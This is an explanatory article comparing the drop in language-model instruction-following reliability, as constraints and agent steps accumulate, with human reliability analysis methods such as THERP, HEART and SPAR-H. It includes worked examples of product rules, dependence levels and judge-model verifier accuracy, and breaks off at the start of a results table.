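# How instruction-following reliability falls as constraints and steps accumulate

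## From one instruction to many: what is being predicted

Instruction-following reliability is how often a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, does what its instructions require. People seldom give a model just one instruction. A customer-service assistant works under pages of standing rules, and a coding assistant may take hundreds of actions to finish a job. Because one miss may spoil the result, a model that gets a single instruction right almost every time can still fail often. Engineers developed human reliability analysis for nuclear plants to address the same problem in people. It gives each step of a procedure an error probability and combines these into a forecast for the whole procedure. It is still unclear how well such forecasts work for language models.

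### A prompt with four constraints

A prompt is the text that goes into the model. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives an example that a reader can check by eye. The prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy and attaches four conditions:

- The essay must not contain the letter "e".
- It must have exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences.
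- No word may be longer than eight letters.
- The words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" must all appear.

Each condition is a constraint, which is a requirement that the response must meet and that someone can check separately from the rest. Researchers also call it an instruction or a rule. The verifier is whatever does the checking. For this essay, a few lines of code are enough to search for the letter and the three words, count paragraphs and sentences, and measure the longest word.

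Suppose a model answers the prompt five times, with these invented results:

| Response | No "e" | Paragraphs | Short words | Required words | All four met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | met | met | yes |
| 2 | met | met | met | met | yes |
| 3 | missed | met | missed | met | no |
| 4 | met | missed | met | met | no |
| 5 | met | met | met | missed | no |

The model met 16 of 20 constraints, so its per-constraint pass rate is 80%. Only two of the five responses met everything, so its all-pass rate is 40%. In general, take *m* responses with *n* constraints each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then

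$$\text{per-constraint pass rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{all-pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is zero if any constraint fails, so the gap between the two rates can be wide. Across the fifteen models that Vasileva tested, responses to prompts with eight constraints met about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of the responses met all eight.

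The per-constraint rate does not determine the all-pass rate. If all four misses in the table had fallen on one response, both rates would be 80%. If they had fallen on four different responses, the per-constraint rate would still be 80%, but the all-pass rate would be 20%. Any forecast of the all-pass rate therefore needs an assumption about how misses cluster.

### Constraints that hold together and steps that follow one another

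The essay's constraints all apply to one text, in no particular order. Many real constraints reach a model through its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that Anthropic had decided to publish the system prompts of its Claude models. The published text is not everything the model receives. Simon Willison's personal weblog quotes Claude describing its context as a core prompt followed by blocks for whichever features and tools are active, such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence on the details, but it suggests how a list of constraints can grow without any one person writing a long list.

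Agents add a second kind of length, the number of steps in a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that builds the model's context, calls tools and tracks state. The agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and each action can count as a step. The unit is partly a matter of choice, since a run can also be measured in tool calls, words processed or minutes. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

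*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the sequential case to keeping a running total. The model receives a list that pairs common words with whole numbers. In the simplest version, it then gets one word per turn, looks up the number and adds it to the total. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The task counts as correct only if every step so far has been correct. An error at turn three therefore fails the task, but turn four can still be a correct step. Step accuracy is the sequential counterpart of the per-constraint rate, and task accuracy is the counterpart of the all-pass rate.

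Steps differ from constraints that apply jointly because each step starts from the results of earlier ones. A wrong total carries forward, and the mistake stays in the record, where it might prompt the model to correct it or might set a bad example. Both effects are weaker when the model writes an essay in one pass. Instruction-following benchmarks make the same distinction. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels constraints that apply jointly "And" and constraints that impose an order "Chain".

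Conversations mix the two. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulates fifty-turn conversations. In one version, the user states three constraints at the start that every reply must meet, which makes 150 separate checks per conversation. A system prompt works in much the same way, since its rules apply to every reply.

### The product rule

The simplest assumption about clustering is that there is none, so that each constraint or step succeeds or fails independently of the others, like separate tosses of a weighted coin. The chance of complete success is then the product of the separate chances:

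$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This is the product rule. When every chance has the same value *p*, the product is $p^n$. In the invented table, each constraint has a pass rate of 80%, and 0.8 to the fourth power is about 41%, close to the 40% in the last column.

For a sequence, Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round and ask how long a task can be before success becomes unlikely. The chance of *t* error-free steps is $p^t$. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s*, taking logarithms and rounding up gives

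$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

With *s* at one half and *p* at 99%, the fraction is 0.693 divided by 0.01005, or 68.97. After 68 steps the chance of a clean run is 50.5%, and at 69 steps it drops just below one half. Other values of *p* give very different lengths:

| Success rate per step | Steps at which the chance of a clean run falls below one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
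| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. The main point Sinha and colleagues draw from the formula is that a gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps can be large on long tasks. High reliability on long tasks also requires a very low error rate per step. A 200-step procedure at 99% per step finishes without error 13% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it needs a per-step success rate of about 99.974%, or one error in roughly 3,900 steps. Similarly, the chance of meeting twenty simultaneous constraints is 82% if each is met 99% of the time, and 36% if each is met 95% of the time.

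### What the rule takes for granted

Sinha and colleagues say that their formula is a simplification. It assumes that each step succeeds independently and at the same rate, and that the model never corrects itself. The figure of 69 steps depends on five assumptions, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

**Equal rates.** Constraints differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, always managed to include a title but met a rule on the count of a specific character only 62% of the time. Multiplying the individual rates accounts for such differences, but using their average introduces error. Three constraints at 100% and one at 62% average 90.5%, which suggests an all-pass rate of 67%, when the product is 62%. Averaging over models can mislead far more, by making the forecast too low.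 Vasileva's pooled rate of 41%, raised to the eighth power, gives less than 0.1%, but the measured rate was 5.7%. One reason is that the models varied widely, from GPT-5.5, which met every constraint on 64% of all its prompts, to Kimi K2.6, which did so on 7%. A pooled average cannot test the product rule, because the rule forecasts how one model will do on a known set of constraints.

The prediction depends heavily on whether errors are **independent**. At 99% per step, the chance of 69 clean steps could be anywhere from 31%, if no two errors fall in the same run, to 99%, if they all fall in the same 1% of runs. Vasileva measured how often 601 pairs of constraints failed together. The average correlation was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always fail together. It was much higher for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number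 of sentences. This supports independence for varied constraints within one response. It doesn't establish independence for steps in a sequence, where Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely.

A success rate measured on one instruction may not hold when nineteen more are added. In Vasileva's data, each added constraint cut the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and vary only the number of constraints. Similarly, success rates on tasks of different lengths can help show whether the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of work given no failure so far, stays constant over a long run.

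The 69-step forecast assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. People catch many of their own slips, and human reliability analysis allows for this. An agent that did the same would last longer than forecast. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and no response in any run removed the faulty state. Estimating how often agents recover requires data that include successful runs, because a sample of failures leaves out every run in which the agent repaired its mistake and went on to succeed.

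Whether one failed step makes the whole task fail depends more on the task than on the model. Under Vasileva's strict scoring, a 48-word answer fails a 50-word requirement, although graded scoring gives it about 0.96. Some users would not care about the two missing words, but a program that reads the output might reject it. Wang and colleagues distinguish an error, a deviation in the state of the run, from a failure, a breach of what the task required. A malformed tool call that the agent then corrects is only an error, while an unauthorised disclosure is a failure however good the final answer is.

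### Programs and judge models as verifiers

Testing any of these assumptions requires a count of failures, and that count depends on the verifier. Some verifiers are programs, and others are language models, called judge models, that classify whether a response meets a constraint.

Harada and colleagues compared the two on ManyIFEval, a benchmark that attaches between one and ten instructions to the same set of writing tasks. A small program checks each instruction. For bullet points, for example, it counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen and compares the total with the number in the prompt. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the responses. The first two columns below show their all-pass rates. The last column is the square of the five-constraint rate in the first, which is what a product rule with a constant rate predicts for ten constraints, since ten is two sets of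 five.

| Verifier | Five constraints | Ten constraints | Forecast for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.574 | 0.213 | 0.329 |
| Judge model | 0.815 | 0.657 | 0.664 |

At ten constraints the judge reported three times as many complete successes as the programs found. As the last column shows, the product rule with a constant rate looks almost exactly right on the judge's figures, but it overestimates complete success by about twelve percentage points on the programs' figures, because the per-constraint rate falls as constraints accumulate. A researcher who relied on the judge would have missed this decline.

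GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it was probably judging its own responses here, since the programs' figures match its own results on the benchmark. Newer judges still have trouble with violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models' verdicts with human labels for 653 constraints, each labelled as met, partly met or not met. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human label 85.8% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have scored 85.0%, because 555 of the constraints were met. The models did better than such a judge on a measure that weights the three labels equally, but they often gave full credit for partial compliance. Wen and colleagues also found violations harder to detect than compliance, and judges did worse as the number of constraints grew. Human annotators had the same difficulty with violations to a lesser degree,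 which suggests that some of the constraints are ambiguous.

Judges can also be too strict. Canaverde and colleagues tested four of them on answers that other models had written to either obey or break a single constraint. The judges caught more than 98% of the deliberate violations but wrongly failed between 9% and 15% of the compliant answers. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than the near misses of a model that is trying to comply, so this result need not contradict findings of leniency. Excess strictness also compounds as constraints accumulate. The judge chosen for SEQUOR's main experiments passed 88.3% of compliant answers. If its errors were independent, it would pass a perfect response on all of ten constraints only 29% of the time.

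The same compounding appears in agent work. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary software, compared both kinds of verifier, programs and a judge model, with human verdicts on 120 tasks. On individual checklist items, the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. On whole tasks, the programs matched 113 of the 120 verdicts and the judge 95, so the gap grew from five points per item to fifteen per task. The programs could inspect the software's state directly, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports substantial noise when judges check detailed criteria in research and coding tasks. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts helped, with diminishing returns.

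*The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using code for every objective check and judge models for matters such as tone. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) divides the work similarly, using a judge model for semantic and legal constraints, and reports an agreement of 0.82 between that judge and human experts. This division limits tests of the product rule. Code cannot check much of what operators ask for in a system prompt, such as tact with an angry customer, so the most trustworthy measurements concern letters, word counts and layout.

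## How human reliability analysis predicts failure step by step

The basic quantity in human reliability analysis is the human error probability, the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. Accidents have been too rare for analysts to measure this probability for a whole emergency procedure (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). Analysts therefore estimate it from the separate steps. The oldest formal method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and most later methods borrow from it.

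### From weapons assembly to the 1983 handbook

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, presented an early version of THERP at a Human Factors Society meeting in November 1962. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set the goal of estimating numerically how much human errors degrade a system of people and machines. Through the rest of the decade, Swain and colleagues gathered measurements in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mostly to support nuclear weapons assembly. Psychologists had measured people on particular tasks, usually to improve particular equipment, so Swain's group had to generalise freely from these figures to tasks that nobody had measured.

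WASH-1400, the US reactor safety study of 1975, extended the method to nuclear power. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes a two-year-old project to expand the error analyses in that study. A draft of the handbook came out for comment in October 1980, a year and a half after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The final version followed in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains in detail how to apply it.

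The probabilities in the 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* come from control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, and from expert judgement where data ran out. Swain and Guttmann say only that the probabilities should be good enough to rank different equipment, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and to make "gross comparisons among plants". Someone deciding whether to add a checklist needs to know only that it will cut errors by roughly a factor of three, but forecasting that a procedure will succeed 98.4% of the time requires much more precise probabilities.

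### One procedure from start to finish

A THERP analysis starts from a human failure event, an outcome that matters to the plant and that people could cause by doing the wrong thing or by doing nothing. The analysts then do a task analysis, in which they split the event into subtasks, usually following the written procedure. As part of this work, they visit the site, walk through the job with operators and watch crews in a simulator.

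Next they draw an event tree. Each subtask is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right. By convention a small letter stands for success and a capital for failure, so "aB" means that the first subtask succeeded and the second failed. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, give a tree for a procedure in which operators must do five things:

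- A: restore signal power.
- B: restore control power.
- C: close valve 1.
- D: close valve 2, which matters only if valve 1 is still open.
- E: activate a pump.

If the operators forget the pump, a supervisor may notice and activate it (F). In the tree, signal power and control power are both essential, the two valves back each other up, and the supervisor provides a chance of recovery, which means noticing an error and undoing it before it does harm.

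The tree has no numbers, so the ones below are for illustration. The analyst begins with a nominal error probability, a generic rate for that type of action. The handbook's rate for skipping an item in a short written procedure without check-off boxes is 0.003, and every subtask here can take that value. The analyst then adjusts for performance-shaping factors, conditions that raise or lower the rate. THERP quantifies only stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. If the crew is under moderately high stress, the rate doubles to 0.006.

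Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence, the degree to which failure on one subtask changes the chance of failure on another. An operator who has just overlooked valve 1 is likely to overlook valve 2, which sits beside it. Using the handbook's equation for high dependence, the analyst raises the chance of missing valve 2 from 0.006 to 0.503. The supervisor is a different person but stands in the same room and hears the same reports, so the analyst assumes moderate dependence and sets the supervisor's chance of missing the pump at 0.148.

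To get the result, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and adds up the paths.

| Path | What goes wrong | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signal power stays off | 0.006 | 0.00600 |
| aB | Control power stays off | 0.994 × 0.006 | 0.00596 |
| abCD | Both valves stay open | 0.994² × 0.006 × 0.503 | 0.00298 |
| abcEF | Valve 1 closes, but nobody starts the pump | 0.994³ × 0.006 × 0.148 | 0.00087 |
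| abCdEF | Only valve 2 closes, and nobody starts the pump | 0.994² × 0.006 × 0.497 × 0.006 × 0.148 | 0.000003 |
| | | **Total** | **0.0158** |

The procedure fails about 1.6% of the time. If all five subtasks were essential and nobody could recover an error, the product rule would give a failure rate of 3.0%. With the same backups, but if the errors were independent, the rate would be 1.2%. Nearly all of the difference between 1.2% and 1.6% comes from the second valve and the supervisor, because these are the points where one step must succeed after another has failed.

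An analysis also has to suggest improvements. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the two power steps, which have no backup, so adding a third valve would help little. Adding check-off boxes to the procedure lowers the nominal error rate to 0.001, and recalculating the tree with that rate gives a failure probability of 0.53%, a third of the original figure. Using the method to compare improvements requires only the ratio between the two error rates to be right.

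Each probability in THERP's tables also has a range. The tabled value is the median of a skewed distribution, and the analyst multiplies it by an error factor to get the upper bound and divides by the same factor to get the lower bound. In Boring and Gertman's example, a probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has a range of 0.0002 to 0.005.

### Five levels of dependence

Let *q* be the chance that a subtask fails when considered by itself. Given that the previous subtask has failed, THERP replaces *q* with one of five values:

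| Level of dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | If *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $q$ | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Low | $(1+19q)/20$ | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | $(1+6q)/7$ | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| High | $(1+q)/2$ | 0.550 | 0.501 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows why the choice of level matters. A checker who misses one error in a thousand when working alone will miss one in twenty under low dependence, however careful the checker is. Boring and Gertman's sample fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes, includes two valves whose failures are dependent. The chance of failing to close valve 1 is 0.01 and the chance of failing to close valve 2 is 0.5, so the probability that both stay open is 0.005. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, it would be 0.0001.

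The five levels are conventions. A figure in Swain and Guttmann's draft shows them as points on a continuum, and the analyst picks one by judgement. All the equations have the form $c + (1-c)q$, where *c* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When the two subtasks have equal failure rates, *c* is the correlation between their failures, so it can be compared with the language-model data. Vasileva's average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints is just above THERP's low level (0.05) and well below its moderate level (0.14).

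Dependence can also reduce errors. Boring and Gertman describe a failure that sets off an audible signal, after which the operator takes more care with the next subtask. They also warn against confusing dependence with a shared condition. Stress that raises every error rate in a scenario creates no dependence unless it changes how the subtasks relate, for example by making operators defer to their supervisor. But if the analyst pools stressed and unstressed cases, errors will appear correlated. If half of all runs have an error rate of 2% per step and half have 18%, the average is 10%. Two steps will both succeed in 81.6% of the pooled runs, compared with the 81% that independence would give. Pooling easy and hard prompts has the same effect.

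### Series and redundancy

Dependence has opposite effects on a chain of essential steps and on a set of backups. The proof is short. Let two steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and failure rates $q_1 = 1-p_1$ and $q_2 = 1-p_2$. Write *C* for the covariance of their successes, which is positive when the two tend to succeed together. By the definition of covariance,

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + C$$

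Failure is one minus success for each step, and subtracting both variables from one leaves their covariance unchanged. So

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_1q_2 + C$$

Because *C* appears in both lines, a positive *C* makes it more likely that both steps succeed and also that both fail. The task is therefore more likely to succeed if both steps are essential, but more likely to fail if the second step is a backup or a check on the first, since it then fails only when both steps do.

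For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the effect at each of THERP's levels is as follows:

| Level | Both steps succeed | Both steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Low | 0.815 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.823 | 0.023 |
| High | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 0.900 | 0.100 |

The chain can gain at most nine percentage points, since two steps cannot both succeed more often than either one does. The backup loses the same nine points, but its failure rate grows tenfold. A designer who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain somewhat, but will greatly overestimate how much a check can be relied on.

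For a longer chain, the chance of complete success is

$$P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)\times\cdots$$

If each step is at least as likely to succeed after a clean record as it is on average, every factor in the product is at least that step's average success rate. The chance that all the steps succeed is then at least the product rule's forecast, and it cannot exceed the lowest single success rate. For example, ten steps at 99% each will all succeed between 90.4% and 99% of the time. With three or more steps, positive correlation between each pair does not guarantee the lower bound, because the condition has to hold for the whole record of earlier successes.

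The rule holds the average success rate of each step fixed, but an early error that causes later ones lowers those averages. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 45% of the time after a failure. Both steps still succeed in 81% of runs, the same as if errors had no influence, because a run that fails the first step has already failed regardless of the second. However, the second step's average success rate drops to 85.5%. Multiplying the averages, 0.9 by 0.855, gives a forecast of 77%, which is lower than the actual 81%. Errors that cause later errors therefore lower the average success rate of later steps without reducing the number of perfect runs. They do matter when the task tolerates some errors or leaves room to repair them.

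### Longer lists, higher rates

The product rule in its simplest form gives each step the same error rate however many steps there are. The handbook's own tables depart from this. Chapter 20 of the 1983 edition gives these chances of leaving out an item when following a written procedure:

| Written procedure | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off boxes, properly used | 0.001 | 0.003 |
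| Without check-off boxes | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The rate applies to each item, so a longer list has more chances for error, and the rate itself is also higher for longer lists. People using a procedure with check-off boxes omit at least one item 1.0% of the time when it has ten items and 3.3% of the time when it has eleven. The real rise is presumably gradual, but Swain and Guttmann set a cutoff at ten items. Their error factor of 3 makes the ranges on either side of it overlap.

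The chance of failure rises more steeply when people rely on memory. For detailed, unwritten oral instructions, the handbook puts the chance of forgetting any given item at 0.001 for one instruction, 0.003 for two, 0.01 for three, 0.03 for four and 0.1 for five. For longer lists, it assumes that the listener will write them down. If the five items in a list carry these rates in order, the listener forgets at least one 14% of the time. If every item carries the rate of 0.1, the figure is 41%. It would be 0.5% if every item kept the single-instruction rate of 0.001.

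So Swain would not have been surprised that GPT-4o's pass rate fell as constraints accumulated, as Harada and colleagues measured. The fall contradicts the formula $p^n$ when *p* is measured on single instructions, but human reliability analysts would not have used that formula for a long list. It is less obvious which of the handbook's tables is the better guide to a prompt. A model has access to the full text of its instructions, like an operator with a written procedure. However, it has no boxes to tick, and it has to apply all the instructions while producing one text, which is closer to an operator working from memory.

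### HEART and SPAR-H

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work. Two widely used methods shorten it by replacing the detailed tables with a base rate and a few multipliers.

J. C. Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in Britain in the mid-1980s. The analyst matches the task to one of a few generic types, each with its own error probability *G*. The analyst then picks out the error-producing conditions that apply. Each has a maximum multiplier *E*, and the analyst judges what proportion *A* of the maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1:

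$$\text{HEP} = G \times \prod_i \left[(E_i-1)A_i + 1\right]$$

Complexity affects the estimate mainly through the generic task type. A complex task that demands high comprehension and skill has a base rate of 0.16, and a routine, highly practised one has a base rate of 0.02. One of the conditions, an overload of a person's capacity to take in information, particularly when several different pieces arrive at once, is close to the problem of many simultaneous constraints. Its maximum multiplier is 6. For example, restoring a system by following a procedure with some checking has a base rate of 0.003. If the overload has two-fifths of its full effect, the multiplier is (6 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 3, and the estimate becomes 0.009.

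SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human method, is a simplified descendant of THERP that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses. It has only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the base rate *N* by eight factors, for available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes:

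$$\text{HEP} = N \times F_1 \times F_2 \times \dots \times F_8$$

A moderately complex task has a factor of 2 and a highly complex one a factor of 5. NRC course slides give the example of recovering a plant's service water under high stress, with high complexity and just enough time. These conditions have factors of 2, 5 and 10, which together raise the probability of failure 100-fold, from 0.001 to 0.1.

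Multiplying can push the result above 1. Barely adequate time, extreme stress and high complexity multiply the diagnosis rate by 250, which would give a "probability" of 2.5. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, in which *F* is the product of all eight factors:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N F}{N(F-1)+1}$$

This formula multiplies the odds of failure by *F*, whereas the simpler one multiplies the probability. The result for the diagnosis example becomes 0.72. The correction hardly changes the result for service water, which becomes 0.091.

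SPAR-H also has a rule for choosing the level of dependence between two actions. The analyst asks whether the same crew performs both, whether they happen close together in time and in the same place, and whether new cues arrive in between. An agent's consecutive actions within one context would look highly dependent by the first three criteria, while the answer to the fourth would vary with what the agent's tools return.

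Neither formula includes the number of requirements as a variable. If a task grew from five constraints to twenty, one analyst might change its rating from "moderately complex" to "highly complex" and raise the estimate by a factor of 2.5, but another might leave the rating alone. The formulas are too coarse to predict the effect of the nineteenth instruction.

### How well the forecasts fit people

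Barry Kirwan and colleagues published the best-known test of these error estimates in 1997. Thirty practising assessors took part, with ten each using THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker technique from the British nuclear industry. They estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew but the assessors did not. For 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the real rates. Across all three methods, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate and 38% within a factor of three.

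An error rate estimated to within a factor of ten is useful for finding the weakest point in a plant, but too imprecise for forecasting whether a long procedure will succeed. At an estimated 0.001 errors per step, a hundred-step procedure should finish without error 90% of the time. If the true rate is ten times higher, it will do so only 37% of the time, and if the rate is ten times lower, 99%.

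Kirwan's assessors estimated single tasks, but real analyses also involve deciding what the tasks are, and the International HRA Empirical Study covered more of this work. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated emergencies at the Halden research reactor's simulator in Norway, and teams of analysts using different methods forecast the results without seeing them. In the standard version of one accident, a ruptured steam generator tube, one of the fourteen crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in time. When the researchers masked the usual signs of the rupture, seven failed, although the procedure and the required actions were largely the same. The analyst teams often disagreed by a factor of ten or more about the probability of a single event. The better forecasts tended to come from teams that had worked out what would make the situation confusing.

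Part of the disagreement could have come from the methods, since few teams used the same one. The follow-up US HRA Empirical Study separated the effects of the method from those of the analysts by having at least two teams apply each method to the same scenarios, with crews from an American plant. Teams using the same method still reached different estimates, largely because they made different assumptions about what the crews would do and which factors mattered. Boring traces such differences to the lack of an agreed standard for how finely to divide a task and to the number of performance-shaping factors, which ranges from one to fifty depending on the method.

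These studies also had little statistical power. If none of fourteen crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, so the result is consistent with forecasts of both 0.001 and 0.1. American operators' simulator examinations provide more data. A validation report for the NRC found that operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. That sample puts the average rate between about 0.8% and 1.5%, though the report warns against drawing direct inferences about real accidents. Experimenters can run a language model on one procedure thousands of times under identical conditions, so the assumptions behind these methods are easier to test on models than on reactor crews.

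### The objection that people are not components

An event tree gives each operator action a fixed chance of failure, much as it does for a mechanical part. This leaves out errors that follow from a mistaken belief about the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it, but the indicator light did not show the valve's true position. The operators had been taught that it was dangerous to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, fill completely with water. They concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency supply. They had not skipped a step by chance but had acted sensibly given what they believed, and a tree built from the steps of the correct procedure has no branch for what they did.

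Boring and Gertman present a general version of this argument from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who regards human error as a symptom of problems in people's tools, tasks and surroundings, and therefore as the starting point for an investigation. If he is right, errors cluster in situations that mislead people, rather than occurring at random, and most people in those situations will fail. A 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant is consistent with this view. Simulator sessions had taught the crew to expect the wrong response from the plant. That flaw would affect every crew with the same training, so a second operator from the same classes could not be relied on to catch it.

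Later methods give more weight to context. In CREAM, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, the analyst first judges how much control people have over their situation, from scrambling to acting strategically, and derives a range of error probabilities from that. ATHEANA, an NRC method, gives context even more weight. According to the NRC slides, it assumes that serious failures by well-trained staff "do not usually occur randomly". Analysts search for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make operators likely to fail. Examples in the slides include misleading information, strong evidence for a wrong explanation and two goals that cannot both be met. A panel of experts then estimates the probabilities.

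The NRC's current method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, from 2022, describes an action through five kinds of mental work: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. Failure in any one of them can make the action fail. Task complexity, scenario familiarity and information quality set the base probabilities, and the other factors, including interruptions and multitasking, act as weights. The analyst separately estimates the chance that time runs out.

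These methods still produce a probability for each action, which goes into the same kind of plant model as before, but they derive it differently. Boring also defends THERP, noting that the 1983 handbook already discusses cognition, context and wrong actions as well as omissions, and that the method is still widely used while some of its successors are not. The Halden results support the critics on at least one point. A single nominal failure rate for a task means little when the actual rate can be one in fourteen or one in two, depending on how the plant's condition appears to operators.

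### Predictions for language models

Most published work that combines human reliability analysis with language models uses the models to help analysts study people. No published study appears to apply THERP, HEART or SPAR-H to a language model and compare the forecast with the model's actual performance. Experiments on models therefore test only the assumptions behind these methods.

THERP's tabulated error rates would not carry over to language models. Boring and Gertman warn against applying such rates to the wrong unit of work, using the example of a pianist who plays the first movement of a Mozart concerto. The movement has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's rate for routine repetitive operations, 0.003 to 0.01 each, the pianist would make 12 to 40 mistakes per performance. Concert pianists do far better, presumably because they have practised whole phrases and do not choose each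 key separately. The same problem arises with a model, because nobody knows in advance which unit, such as a word or a tool call, has a stable error rate.

The assumptions do carry over, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could refute.

| Assumption | Prediction for a model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | The all-pass rate equals the product of the pass rates that the model achieves in the same prompts | A consistent gap in either direction |
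| Error rates rise with the length of a list | The pass rate on one constraint falls as others join it, with the task unchanged | A flat pass rate |
| People follow written steps better than remembered ones | Repeating an instruction next to the step that needs it reduces errors | No improvement |
| Neighbouring steps are positively dependent | Errors bunch in a minority of runs, leaving more perfect runs than the product of average step rates | Errors spread as evenly as chance would spread them, or more so |
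| A checker who resembles the worker shares the worker's errors | A model misses more errors in its own work than in equally difficult work from a different model | Equal detection rates |
| Performance-shaping factors multiply | If one condition doubles a low error rate and another triples it, the two together raise it about sixfold | A joint effect far from sixfold |
| Context forces errors | On repeated attempts, a given prompt mostly succeeds or mostly fails | Similar failure rates on all prompts of the same type |

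Some of these effects can hide one another. Suppose that a model meets each of ten constraints 98% of the time when each is given alone. The product rule then predicts that it will meet all ten 82% of the time. If the pass rate per constraint drops to 97% when all ten appear together, the prediction falls to 74%. But if the failures also tend to occur in the same responses, the measured rate could still be 82%. An experimenter who compared only the first prediction with the result would wrongly conclude that constraints fail independently and that the pass rate per constraint stays constant. To tell the effects apart, the experimenter needs the pass rate for each constraint alone, the pass rate for each alongside the others, and a record of which constraints failed together.

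## Many constraints in one response: does the product rule hold?

Multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints predicts the all-pass rate to within a few percentage points for most models, provided those rates were measured on prompts that already contain all the constraints. Using rates from prompts with a single constraint usually gives a forecast that is far too high. The evidence comes mainly from three experiments in which researchers varied the number of constraints and used programs to check whether responses met them. The researchers disagree about why the individual rates fall as constraints are added.

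### Pass rates alone and together

Harada and colleagues tested the product rule on two benchmarks, ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP. ManyIFEval adds up to ten instructions from a set of 15 to each of 216 writing tasks. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, to each of 500 short Python problems. In both, they combined only instructions that don't conflict.

They then compared several ways of predicting the all-pass rate for six models, fitting each method on one set of tasks and testing it on another. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

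| Method | 5 writing instructions | 10 writing instructions | 3 style rules | 6 style rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of rates from single-instruction prompts | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
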